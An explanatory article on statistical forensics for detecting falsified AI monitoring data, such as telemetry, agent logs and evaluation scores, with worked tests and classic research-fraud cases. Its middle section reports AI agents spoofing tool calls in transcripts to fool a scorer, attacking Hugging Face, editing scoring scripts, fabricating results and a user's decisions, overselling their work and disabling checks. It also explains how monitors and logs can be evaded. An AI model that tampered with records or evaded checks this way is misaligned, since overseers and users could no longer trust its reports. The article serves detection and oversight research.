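# Detecting AI tampering with monitoring data through forensic tests for implausible regularity

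## What is monitoring data, and what does a forensic test look for in it?

Monitoring data are the records people use to judge what an AI system has done: readings from the hardware it runs on, logs and transcripts of its actions, and the results of its evaluations. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators depend on these records because nobody can watch every action of a system that works quickly and for long periods. This dependence becomes a weakness when the system or its operators can write to the records. Falsification is any change that makes a record inaccurate.

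Scientists and accountants had to deal with invented numbers long before AI monitoring existed, and statisticians have built tests to detect them. Stanford University's *Statistical Forensics* describes the field as techniques for assessing how credible a scientific study is. Many of the tests look for implausible regularity, meaning less variation or more pattern than honest measurement would produce. Whether they can detect invented numbers in an AI system's records depends first on what those records contain and who writes them.

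### Three kinds of record and their writers

Telemetry is the stream of readings that a machine reports about its own operation. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most AI computing, reports its power draw, temperature and clock speed, updating them tens of times a second. A regulator might use these readings to check whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an existing one. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that software under the operator's control collects these readings, so an operator could report values that no sensor measured. The paper's experiment instead used a current probe clamped around the chip's power supply. The probe picks up much the same physical activity, but the auditor owns it and records its readings.

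*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses "logs" as a broader term for any record generated by using an AI system: prompts, responses, tool calls (requests to run an outside program such as a web browser), the tools' outputs, timestamps and counts of the text processed. The transcript is the sequence of inputs and outputs.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a teaching example in which three programs record the same event, a firm's AI agent emailing a document. The agent controls only its own log, which gives the recipient, a digital fingerprint of the attachment, the permission the agent relied on and the time, 10:02:14. The authorization server, which issues permissions, logged a person's approval three seconds earlier, and the mail gateway logged the delivery one second later.

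Most agents keep a simple text log that a malicious add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Traditional operating systems, by contrast, restrict who may change their logs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed existing approaches to recording agents' behaviour and found only two with any protection that would reveal tampering.

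Evaluation results are the scores a system earns on set tasks. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log for every task it runs. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log holds each question, the model's answer, the target answer and the score, along with totals computed by a separate scoring program. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, agents attempted 40 hacking challenges in each of ten independent runs, for 400 attempts in total, and passed an attempt by submitting the correct hidden code. Because the framework writes the log, the model controls only its own answers unless it can reach the framework's files.

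### How a record becomes false

The ways of making a record false differ a good deal in how much statistical trace they leave. Fabrication, in which someone or something invents values with no measurement behind them, offers a forensic test its best target. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports a plain instance from the Earth sciences: after a download failed, AI agents filled variables named like model output with numbers from a random-number generator. An inventor has to supply everything that measurement supplies for free, including the amount of scatter, its shape and the way one variable moves with another. A generator with the wrong settings will get some of this wrong. (Made-up values are not always illegitimate. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* sets apart simulation and imputation, the filling of gaps with estimates, when researchers document them.)

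Alteration starts from real values and changes some of them, for instance by turning failed tasks into passes. AI agents have tampered with transcripts in a related way. In one investigation, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that agents had disguised which commands they ran in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. How visible an alteration is depends on its extent. *Can I trust this paper?* notes that people who adjust research data to fit a hypothesis tend to remove outliers, which shrinks the overall variation and can make the reported effects unnaturally large. One altered score among 400 would leave almost nothing for a statistical test to detect.

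Replay is harder to catch. Gargiulo and Kulp describe an operator who plays back telemetry from a permitted job while running a hidden one. A sensor did measure the noise in the recording, so a test of the noise's size and shape should find nothing odd. Exact repetition can reveal a replay, but only if the checker also has the original stretch of data and the operator has not altered the copy.

Omission can make a log misleading even if every remaining entry is true. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. A log containing only the final, approved email would be accurate but would leave out the blocked attempt. Zhao separates integrity (nobody has changed the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry), since no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody recorded.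 Selective omission sometimes leaves a trace. Dropping the worst of many runs, for example, narrows the spread of the rest, but removing a whole episode may leave the remaining numbers looking ordinary.

The last kind is misattribution, in which a real value appears as the result of a different run, experiment or metric. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims in 18 papers by AI research agents. Of the claims that lacked proper support, about four in five matched a value in the agent's own files that belonged to something else. An automatic search for the number anywhere in those files, the obvious check, accepted 87–95% of these misattributions. A test of statistical noise has much the same difficulty, because the noise in a misattributed value comes from a real experiment. The misattributed value lacks provenance, the traceable link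 from a reported value to the run or instrument that produced it.

US research law treats fabrication and falsification as separate offences. Fordham University's *Public Health Service Regulation* defines fabrication as making up data, and falsification as changing or omitting data or manipulating the research process. For machine records, it is more convenient to use "falsification" for all five kinds, including fabrication, because an overseer who finds a false record will often not know at first which kind it is.

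### The logic of a forensic test

Weighing the same bag of flour ten times on a sensitive scale gives ten slightly different readings. Small errors will outnumber large ones, and occasionally a reading will be far off. Real measurement has noise of a roughly predictable size and shape. Someone who invents the readings has to imitate that noise, which is hard to do by hand. *Central data monitoring in the multicentre randomised SafeBoosC-III trial*, a paper on data checks in a clinical trial, gives the difficulty of faking natural variance as a reason why invented measurements may have an odd distribution.

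To turn this intuition into a test, an investigator needs a null model, which is a statistical description of what honest data would look like. Sometimes the investigator can derive one from probability theory. In other cases, the investigator simulates honest sampling many thousands of times and counts how often the simulated data look as odd as the suspect data. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) traces this method through several psychology scandals. In clinical trials, many hospitals collect the same measurements, so investigators can compare each site with the others. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* reviews methods for doing this, including one that flags repeated measurements that are too similar. An overseer of AI systems could presumably compare one chip with its neighbours, or one evaluation run with earlier runs.

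Suppose a log records ten runs of a 100-task evaluation, each with between 48 and 52 passes. Under a null model in which each task independently has a 50% chance of a pass, a single run falls in that range about 38% of the time, and ten runs in a row do so about once in 15,000 times. The p-value is therefore about 1 in 15,000. It is the probability of data at least this extreme if the null model is correct, not the probability that the record is honest.

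The evaluation example is a left-tail test, which checks whether data fit an expectation too closely, whereas the usual statistical test checks whether they fit it too badly. "Left tail" refers to the low end of the range of possible departures from the expectation.

Crone and Green give an example that applies the same idea to p-values themselves. When there is no real effect, the p-values from honest comparisons should scatter evenly between 0 and 1. A hypothetical researcher reports three: 0.918, 0.920 and 0.911. Values so near 1 mean that each comparison came out very close to no difference at all. The reversed Fisher test subtracts each value from 1, adds up the natural logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2:

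−2 × [ln(0.082) + ln(0.080) + ln(0.089)] = 14.89

Honest data would give a result this large about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). The result is this large because the three p-values are close to 1. Crone and Green describe them as excessively similar, but three identical p-values of 0.5 would give an unremarkable 0.65 on the same test.

A test's false-positive rate is the share of honest records that it flags, and its detection rate (also called sensitivity or power) is the share of falsified records that it flags. A stricter threshold usually lowers the false-positive rate but misses more falsified records. A threshold of p < 0.001 should flag at most one honest record in a thousand, but only if the null model is right.

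Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen falsified record a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not set the score above which a record should be flagged, and it does not account for the base rate, the share of all records that are falsified. When that share is small, most flagged records can be honest even if the test rarely errs.

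### What a flag establishes

A flag shows that the data are unlikely under the stated null model, but that model may be wrong. In the evaluation example, the system might always solve the same fifty tasks and always fail the other fifty. Its honest score would then be 50 every time, and the figure of one in 15,000 would not be evidence of tampering. A milder form of this problem occurs whenever an evaluation repeats a fixed set of easy and hard tasks, because the totals will vary less than those of coin tosses with the same average pass rate.

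Ordinary software also produces patterns that resemble falsification. If an evaluation crashes and a researcher retries it, Inspect reuses the finished samples and writes a new log beside the old one. The two logs then contain identical entries, even though no replay attack occurred. Inspect also lets researchers correct scores, for example when they find a bug in the grading program. The changed score is legitimate, and the log can keep the original along with the editor's name and reason for the change.

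The monitors of the SafeBoosC-III trial class odd data as suspected outliers (such as a typing slip), suspected misunderstandings (such as a hospital using a different unit of measurement) or suspected fabrication. They use the last label only for patterns that neither the other categories nor clinical differences can explain. Uneven final digits can also have an innocent cause. For example, a nurse who reads a thermometer to the nearest half degree will record only zeros and fives in the last place. The Embassy of Good Science's *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication*, an introduction to tests on final digits, does not allow for this when it states that "If the distribution of numbers is not uniform, the numbers are falsified."

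Crone and Green take the sounder view that an anomaly can mark a study for further investigation but cannot show misconduct on its own. The legal standard is stricter. Under the current US rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a finding of research misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and proven by a preponderance of the evidence. A p-value does not directly establish any of these. *Honest Error* (2025), guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity, directs investigators to check the raw records, whether the problem recurs elsewhere in the person's work, and whether an honest mistake is scientifically plausible. If there are many errors, it suggests checking whether most of them favoured the hypothesis.

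An unconfirmed number is weaker evidence of tampering than an anomalous one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a reported value only when it can match the value to the right source. Of the values the program could not certify, human annotators judged 57% in one sample and 72% in another to be traceable.

FitzGerald, in *Segregate Assessment of Data Validity from the More Complex Issue of Fraud*, argues that institutions should assess whether data are valid separately from whether anyone committed fraud, because validity is much easier to determine. This advice suits AI oversight well. If a chip's power readings cannot be right, a regulator should stop relying on them at once, whether the cause is a broken sensor, a dishonest operator or an AI system with access to the file. To find the cause, the regulator needs evidence from outside the file, such as a list of who had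 permission to change it or a second record, like the mail gateway's, that the suspect could not write to.

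## Have AI systems falsified their own records?

AI agents have altered transcripts of their own actions, rewritten the code that scored them and submitted fabricated experimental results. Most known cases come from tests of AI agents, where investigators could check the record against the agent's transcript, its files or a correct answer. Statistical tests for invented data did not help expose the main cases.

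### Altered transcripts at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. An agent passes a task by breaking into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieving a secret code called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

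OpenAI then gave three outside researchers six days on its premises. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was Redwood Research's chief scientist. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts examined, or roughly 7%. In a spoofed tool call, the transcript shows one command or result when something else happened.

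The 7% figure does not apply to AI agents in general. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the message board, where the spoofing tools circulated. About 95% of the agents involved were also copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as specified. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. The agents worked out how to generate flags without breaking in, but they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would read the transcript and reject a flag obtained that way, so they were preparing false evidence to get past it. OpenAI ran no such check. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning about transcript tampering always concerned the scorer and never people. They found only small tests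 of spoofing, with no sign that an agent had gone on to fake a whole solution.

An early scan for deceptive behaviour missed the spoofing. After follow-up work found some examples, the investigators ran a new scan for transcript tampering. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read every transcript in sections and listed suspicious entries, and further analysis of those entries produced the count of 96. The small tests were easy to recognise because the results did not match the commands. One recorded command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and the command finished at once. The agent then noted in its recorded reasoning that the spoof had worked.

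The agents did not try to disguise this reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators could therefore use the reasoning as a second, unaltered account of events. An agent that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

The count of 96 is a minimum because the new scan missed several known cases, including spoofing by the agent that had started the message board. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents took part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They add that sufficiently skilled tampering might leave no trace in a transcript, although they would have expected to see some intermediate attempts first.

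Some agents also edited or deleted log files they could access. This did not change the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate mechanism recorded those. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the action that had written each one. They found the action for 93 and the probable author for six more. The board and the transcripts were separate records, so this match was good evidence that few transcripts were missing.

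### Tampered scores

An agent can also change the program that produces its score, without altering its transcript. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. They told each agent to improve the score and let it edit any file in its folder, including the training program and the evaluation script.

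A reference program recomputed every score. In the protected versions of the experiment, it ran from a copy outside the agent's reach. The researchers also recorded a digital fingerprint of the evaluation script, and any edit to the script would change that fingerprint. Agents tried to change the scoring in half of the runs. Where their edits took effect, reported scores tended to exceed the true ones. Scoring with the outside copy stopped all of this tampering but increased the median running time by 25–31%.

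Atinafu and Cohen did not treat a mismatch between the two scores as proof of tampering. In 11 of 240 control runs with an unprotected script, the scores differed even though the control agent had edited nothing. They labelled these runs inconclusive and reported no false positives. This is weak evidence that the method avoids false positives, because a fingerprint cannot change when the agent makes no edits. A harder control would include agents that edit the scoring script for a good reason, such as fixing a bug. The two models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old, so the 50% rate is a poor guide to how current systems behave.

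Evidence from larger models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Hamin and Edelman reported in November 2025 that CAISI had built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents succeeded by finding the answer online in 0.3% of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real software, they succeeded by looking up later versions of the code in 0.1% of the logs and by disabling checks inside the code in 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on an internal version of CVE-Bench. Agents there were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, but some overwhelmed the server until it stopped responding.

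These rates are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases. They also mostly measure cheating rather than falsified logs. When an agent looks up an answer, the transcript accurately records the search, but the score is a misleading measure of the agent's ability. Because the agents had left the transcripts intact, CAISI could find the cheating by reading them.

Some models came closer to falsification by editing the tests used to grade their work. According to CAISI, this never succeeded because the scoring system restored the original test files before grading.

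### Invented results

The clearest case of fabrication comes from physics. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published papers. Specialists at Peking University had first reproduced each paper, and another specialist had checked their work, so the grading program had correct code and data for comparison. The instructions banned hard-coded outputs, which are numbers typed into a program instead of computed by it.

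In several tasks, agents submitted invented data. This usually happened after a simulation crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge. The agent then filled the output files with values from a simplified formula, a fitted curve or a list of constants instead of finding the fault. One agent wrote most of a program for simulating a quantum system, but the scripts that produced the figures used exponential curves with preset decay rates instead of the program. Several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

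Smoothness alone would not have revealed the fabrication, because a working simulation of this type also produces smooth curves. In laboratory measurements, a perfect exponential curve with no scatter would look very suspicious. A wrong answer doesn't prove fabrication either. The best agent scored only 21% for the accuracy of its data, and many of the errors came from honest mistakes such as a missing factor in a formula. The comparison with correct results showed that something was wrong, and the agent's code showed that it had skipped the simulation.

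A much higher figure comes from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that gives agents open-ended machine-learning research tasks and uses a language model to judge the work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that its creators, Chen and colleagues, found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the cases inspected. Because the figure combines the two categories, the share of outright fabrication could be much lower.

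### Reports that do not match the work

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. For each problem, an agent had to do the research and submit a paper with its code and logs. Scientists proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own earlier papers and reviewed the grading criteria. One set of criteria covered integrity, including whether the numbers in an agent's paper could be traced to its logs.

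A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four verdicts agreed that it was. Of the 135 submissions, 21 met every integrity criterion. Among the 114 that failed, the paper did not match the code in 90, reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, the agent claimed work it had not completed in 68, and hard-coded results were presented as computed ones in only two.

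Lee and colleagues call the 114 submissions "not honest", which goes too far if it implies intent to deceive. A submission could fail on a single criterion, although only 31 would have passed even if the standard had been relaxed to 90% of the criteria. Some false claims also look like careless checking. Claude Fable 5 left four of its planned experiments out of its schedule. It then built a program to check for missing runs against the same faulty schedule, and the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete.

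The pass rate also depends on the judge. GPT-6 Astra graded all the submissions, including its own, which had the highest pass rate, at 11 of 15. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different company's model regrade 30 submissions under the same criteria, and it passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. It ranked the developers' agents in the same order, which is some evidence against favouritism, but 30 submissions are too few to settle the question. In their hand-labelled sample from this benchmark, misattribution appeared to be the main problem with unsupported numbers.

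Benchmarks may push agents into unusual behaviour by setting very hard or impossible tasks. A survey of 8,600 real coding sessions gives some idea of how agents behave in ordinary use. The researchers took the sessions from a public dataset and their own coding traffic, and had Claude Opus 5 look for two behaviours. The first was "overselling", which meant reports that would leave a reasonable user thinking the work was more complete or better tested than it was. The second was "monitor evasion", which meant weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. In the public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion.

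In one severe case, an agent clearly fabricated a user's decisions. It was supposed to interview the user about a software project, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank replies. The agent wrote down a specific choice for each question and saved the list as the user's decisions, for other agents to rely on. The user found out only when they saw decisions they had never made.

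These rates are rough. An AI judge made the decisions, and the researchers refined its instructions mainly by checking the cases it had flagged as severe. This should reduce false alarms but reveals little about what the judge missed. Different models also worked on different, non-random sets of sessions, so the data cannot show which model is most honest. Monitor evasion often involves no false record. For example, an agent may switch off a required review without lying about it, but any problems the review would have recorded then go unrecorded.

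### How investigators found the false records

| What the record got wrong | Kind of falsification | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and results in OpenAI's transcripts | Alteration | AI scan of transcripts, the agents' reasoning, and results that did not fit the commands |
| Scores from edited evaluation scripts | Alteration | Trusted copy of the scoring code and a file fingerprint |
| Physics data with no simulation behind them | Fabrication | Experts' correct results and the agents' code |
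| A user's answers to 16 questions | Fabrication | The user's complaint and the transcript |
| Numbers from the wrong experiment or run | Misattribution | Tracing each number to the agent's files |
| A completeness check that left out four planned runs | Omission | Comparison with the original plan |

CAISI's cases do not fit the table well because most of the logs were accurate. None of the cases involved replay, but that may only be because these studies examined transcripts, code and papers, whereas replay is mainly a threat to telemetry.

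No investigator in these cases relied on a test for implausible regularity, so the cases do not show whether one would have worked. Such a test would often have had little to examine, because a spoofed command is text and a single inflated score has no variation to measure. The research papers are more promising for this kind of test, because a machine-learning experiment often repeats the same training run with different random starting points. An agent that invented those repeated results would also have to make them vary believably.

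The known cases are also likely to be the easiest to detect. Each was discovered because other evidence, such as a transcript, a correct answer or a set of working files, contradicted the false record. An overseer who receives only a table of numbers from the suspected system cannot make these comparisons, and may have little to examine except how the numbers vary.

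## How can a test tell that data vary too little?

A test for too little variation needs a null model, and probability theory sometimes supplies one directly. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, for example, predict the proportions in which traits appear among a plant's offspring, and how far each crop departs from them depends on chance. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher used this to check the pea counts Mendel had published seventy years earlier.

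### Mendel's peas

In one experiment Mendel crossed peas that had round seeds with peas that had wrinkled ones, bred from the hybrids and counted 7,324 seeds in the next generation. His theory predicts three round seeds for every wrinkled one, or 5,493 and 1,831. He reported 5,474 and 1,850, so each count missed by 19. The chi-square statistic squares each miss, divides it by the predicted count and adds the results:

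19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831 = 0.26

If the theory is right and the counts were recorded honestly, this statistic averages 1 over many repetitions. The average equals the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of counts that can vary independently. Only one can vary here, because the number of round seeds fixes the number of wrinkled ones for a given total. Fisher used the statistic as a left-tail test, looking for values that were too small. A single value of 0.26 is not suspicious, since honestly recorded data would fall below it about 39% of the time. But chi-square values from independent experiments can be added together, along with their degrees of freedom, so a run of close fits produces an unusually small total.

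Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, reasoned that most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations, so invented data will tend to match expectation too closely. Mendel's experiment on three traits at once gave a chi-square of 15.3, when genuine data would average 26. A value that low could occur by chance once in twenty trials. Across all the experiments, chi-square totalled 41.6 on 84 degrees of freedom, and Fisher put the probability of a total that low at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, checked this by simulating the experiments a million times and got 2 in 100,000.

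Fisher's second clue was that Mendel's data matched a prediction that was slightly wrong. Some plants that showed a dominant trait carried a hidden recessive factor. To identify these carriers, Mendel grew ten offspring from each plant and checked for the recessive trait. A carrier has a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of producing ten offspring without the trait, and Mendel would then have counted it as a non-carrier. Among 600 plants, he should therefore have found about 222 apparent non-carriers. He expected 200 and reported 201. Fisher calculated that chance would produce a deviation this favorable to Mendel's expectation once in 29 trials. The three-trait experiment deviated in the same direction, and chance would produce the combined deviation only once in 444 trials. Fisher suggested that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived Mendel.

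Fisher also considered that someone sorting misshapen or discoloured seeds might unintentionally classify unclear cases in the theory's favour. This could not explain the results based on whole plants, whose traits were easier to tell apart.

Pires and Branco proposed that Mendel repeated experiments that came out badly and published the better result. In their model, he repeats an experiment whenever its p-value is below about 0.2. Simulated data then fit the theory as closely as Mendel's about a third of the time, so his close overall fit is no longer surprising. Mendel did mention further experiments without giving their numbers, which supports the idea. But when he repeated his test of pod colour, he published both the first result, 60 to 40, and the second, 65 to 35. Dropping the poorer results would still be falsification by omission, even if he invented no numbers.

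Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, dispute that Mendel's results vary too little. Some seeds fail to germinate, so Mendel is unlikely to have grown exactly ten offspring from every plant, as Fisher assumed, and he never stated the number for the three-trait experiment. Two of his traits may also have come from the same set of plants, in which case Fisher should not have added their chi-squares as if they were independent. These objections are reasonable, but their new total is less convincing. Ellis and colleagues added four results that earlier analysts had left out, which raised the chi-square to between 86 and 91, against an expected 88. But Mendel had published those four as the extremes of his data, and results chosen for being extreme will inflate any measure of variation. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge this and offer another grouping without the four results,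 in which they found no significant departure from the expected distribution.

The dispute has lasted ninety years because the test measures only how closely the data fit. Fabrication, selective repetition and a wrong assumption about independence can all make the fit look too close.

### Groups that agree too well

Few psychological theories predict exact proportions, but psychology papers do report each group's mean and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual scores spread around that mean. Uri Simonsohn, a researcher at the Wharton School, realised that he could use these figures to simulate honest samples. *Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) describes two cases he found this way.

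The first was a 2011 paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues on whether people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, participants went up to a theatre stage, went down to the orchestra pit or stayed at the ordinary level, and then poured hot sauce for another person to eat. The average amounts differed greatly, at 39.7, 85.7 and 65.7 grams, but the standard deviations were almost the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

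Simonsohn measured this agreement by taking the standard deviation of the three standard deviations, which is 0.54. He then simulated three groups of 15 scores 100,000 times, drawing them from bell curves with the reported means and a shared standard deviation of 25.11. The three simulated standard deviations agreed at least as closely as the reported ones in 1.3% of the simulations. The shared standard deviation gave Sanna the benefit of the doubt, because such close agreement would be even less likely if the groups' underlying spreads differed.

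A result of 1.3% is too weak to support an accusation. The paper's other two experiments gave 5.3% and 2.6%. To combine all three, Simonsohn divided each experiment's measure of agreement by how much a standard deviation normally varies in samples of that size, then averaged the results. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had standard deviations as similar as Sanna's.

Simonsohn had run the test because the numbers already looked odd to him, and a p-value overstates the evidence when someone chooses the test after seeing the data. He therefore looked for the same pattern in other studies. Other researchers who used similar tasks had reported much more varied standard deviations. An earlier paper by Sanna and colleagues had the same anomaly, with odds below 1 in 58 billion. Simonsohn then obtained the raw data for the 2011 paper and drew his simulated samples from the actual scores instead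 of a bell curve. The probability hardly changed, so an unusual distribution of scores could not explain the anomaly.

The second case involved Dirk Smeesters, a psychologist at Erasmus University Rotterdam. The means were too similar, but the standard deviations were not suspicious. Smeesters and a colleague had given 169 people a writing task in a coloured folder, followed by 20 general-knowledge questions. They predicted high scores in six of the twelve groups and low scores in the other six. The six high means ranged only from 11.43 to 12.07, and the six low ones from 9.07 to 9.78. Individual scores had a standard deviation of nearly 3, and most groups had 14 members, so sampling error alone should typically have given the means within each set a standard deviation of about 0.75. The reported means had less than a third of that. In Simonsohn's simulations, means this close together appeared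 21 times in 100,000.

Smeesters suggested that he might have miscoded the answers to two questions. Simonsohn replied that miscoding adds noise, which would push the means further apart. He also found that the data from another Smeesters study lacked an expected positive correlation. Participants had stated how much they would pay for each of two nearly identical T-shirts. People who offer more for one such shirt usually offer more for the other. When Simonsohn asked new participants the same question, the two prices had a correlation of 0.80, compared with −0.67 in Smeesters's data.

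Both researchers resigned. Neuroskeptic's *Using Science to Sniff out Science That's Too Good to Be True* reports that a university committee found Smeesters guilty and that journals retracted several of his papers. Simonsohn's statistics started both investigations, but the raw data did much to rule out innocent causes. He mentions a third case in which he was almost certain of fraud but could not settle the matter without raw data.

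### Averages in a straight line

The most disputed case concerned Jens Förster, a social psychologist at the University of Amsterdam. In 2012 an anonymous complainant sent the university an analysis of three of his papers, which reported 40 experiments. Each experiment had three groups, and Förster's theory predicted a low, a middle and a high average score. The middle average nearly always fell exactly halfway between the other two, which the theory did not predict.

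Honest averages should miss the halfway point even if the true effect is perfectly linear, because each group is a small sample. Matuschek (2015), in *Fraud detection with statistics*, gives a simple test. If the three averages are x₁, x₂ and x₃, their departure from a straight line is

z = x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃

With n people in each group and standard deviations s₁, s₂ and s₃, honest sampling gives z a variance of (s₁² + 4s₂² + s₃²)/n. Dividing z² by this variance gives a chi-square value with one degree of freedom. An investigator can add up the values from all of a paper's experiments, as Fisher did with the peas. A total far below the number of experiments means the lines are too straight. The calculation favours the researcher under suspicion, because any real curve in the effect would make z larger.

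The complaint used a closely related test, which put the odds of such straight lines at 1 in 179 million for the 2012 paper and 1 in 508 quintillion (508 followed by 18 zeros) for all three papers together. Matuschek's version gave less extreme odds, between about 1 in 1 million and 1 in 140 million for each paper, but such straight lines were still very unlikely. *Fake-Data Colada*, by Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), used simulation. Across the 12 experiments in the 2012 paper, the middle average missed the halfway point between the high and low averages by a mean of only 2.3% of the distance between them. None of the 100,000 simulated papers came that close.

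The figure of 1 in 508 quintillion is much more precise than its assumptions justify. In the comments on Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting?*, the statistician Christian Hennig pointed out that people had probably computed the p-value only after noticing the straight lines. He also noted that the test assumes continuous measurements, whereas many of Förster's scores were whole numbers, which could especially distort very small probabilities. He still thought the data looked "pretty fishy". Even a correction factor of a million would leave odds of about 1 in 500 trillion.

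The Dutch national board for research integrity answered part of Hennig's objection by having an expert analyse the men and women separately, which made the straight lines disappear. Discover's *Explaining The Oddness of Jens Förster's Data* argues that whole-number scores would have affected these smaller groups too. Selective reporting is also an unlikely explanation, since researchers who select results usually want a significant difference and have no reason to want a straight line. The article suggests how someone inventing scores might produce one by accident. If they want an average of 7, they may follow a high number with a low one to keep the column looking random. The highs and lows then cancel out too well, and the average ends up too close to 7.

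The board called the conclusion that someone had manipulated the data "unavoidable", according to Retraction Watch's *Förster report cites “unavoidable” conclusion of data manipulation* (2014). The board also relied on the lack of a proper account of the raw questionnaires. Förster denied manipulating the data but said he could not rule out that someone else had.

The university then asked three statisticians to examine more of his work. They found strong evidence of untrustworthy data in eight articles, unclear evidence in three and none in four, according to Retraction Watch's *Yet another investigation casts doubt on Forster's findings, he responds with outrage* (2015). One of the three, Klaassen, had developed a new measure for this purpose. The measure, described in *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression Results in Scientific Integrity Studies* (2014), compares how well honest sampling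 explains a result with how well the best-fitting dependence between the groups explains it.

Matuschek showed that this measure is biased against honest researchers. The investigator may choose whichever dependence fits the data best, including none, so the value for an experiment can never fall below 1. Klaassen multiplied the values from a paper's experiments, so each additional experiment could add to the evidence of manipulation but never reduce it. About one honest experiment in four would at least double the product. One of the papers that the statisticians had placed in the "strong" category had an unremarkable p-value of 0.25 on Matuschek's test. His criticism weakens the case against that paper but not against the three in the original complaint.

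The official outcome was mixed as well. Förster's 2012 paper had already been retracted when he agreed to two more retractions in a settlement with the German Society for Psychology. Retraction Watch's *Publisher won’t retract two papers, despite university’s request* (2017) reports that the American Psychological Association refused to retract two others that the university wanted retracted. According to Replication Index's *Jens Forster and the Credibility Crisis in Social Psychology* (2021), Förster also gave up a €5 million research award without admitting wrongdoing and later left academia, although the German society's investigation did not conclude that he had committed fraud.

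### Twenty runs of a benchmark

The same chi-square test works on AI evaluation results. Suppose a developer reports twenty runs of a 100-item benchmark, with an average score of 70% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An overseer wants to know whether the scores are too consistent.

The simplest null model gives the system a 70% chance of solving each item, independently of the others. The variance of a run's score is then 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21, and its standard deviation is the square root of 21, or 4.58 points. The reported variance is 1.5² = 2.25. To compare the two, the overseer multiplies the reported variance by the number of runs minus one, and divides by the expected variance:

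19 × 2.25 / 21 = 2.04

Honest scores would give a chi-square of around 19, because there are twenty runs and the overseer loses one degree of freedom by estimating the average from them. If the scores were honest, the probability of a value as low as 2.04 would be about 4 in 10 million. This is stronger evidence than Simonsohn had against Sanna's 2011 paper, and the overseer might feel justified in accusing the developer.

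But benchmark items differ in difficulty. Suppose the system always solves 65 of the items, never solves 25, and solves each of the remaining 10 half the time. Its average is still 70%. Only the last 10 items can change the score from run to run, so the variance is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.58 points. The statistic becomes 19 × 2.25 / 2.5 = 17.1, which is ordinary.

| | Every item has a 70% chance | 65 always solved, 25 never, 10 half the time |
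|---|---|---|
| Expected standard deviation | 4.58 points | 1.58 points |
| Chi-square on 19 degrees of freedom | 2.04 | 17.1 |
| Left-tail probability | About 4 in 10 million | About 42% |
| Standard deviation that would raise a flag at p < 0.001 | Below about 2.4 points | Below about 0.8 points |

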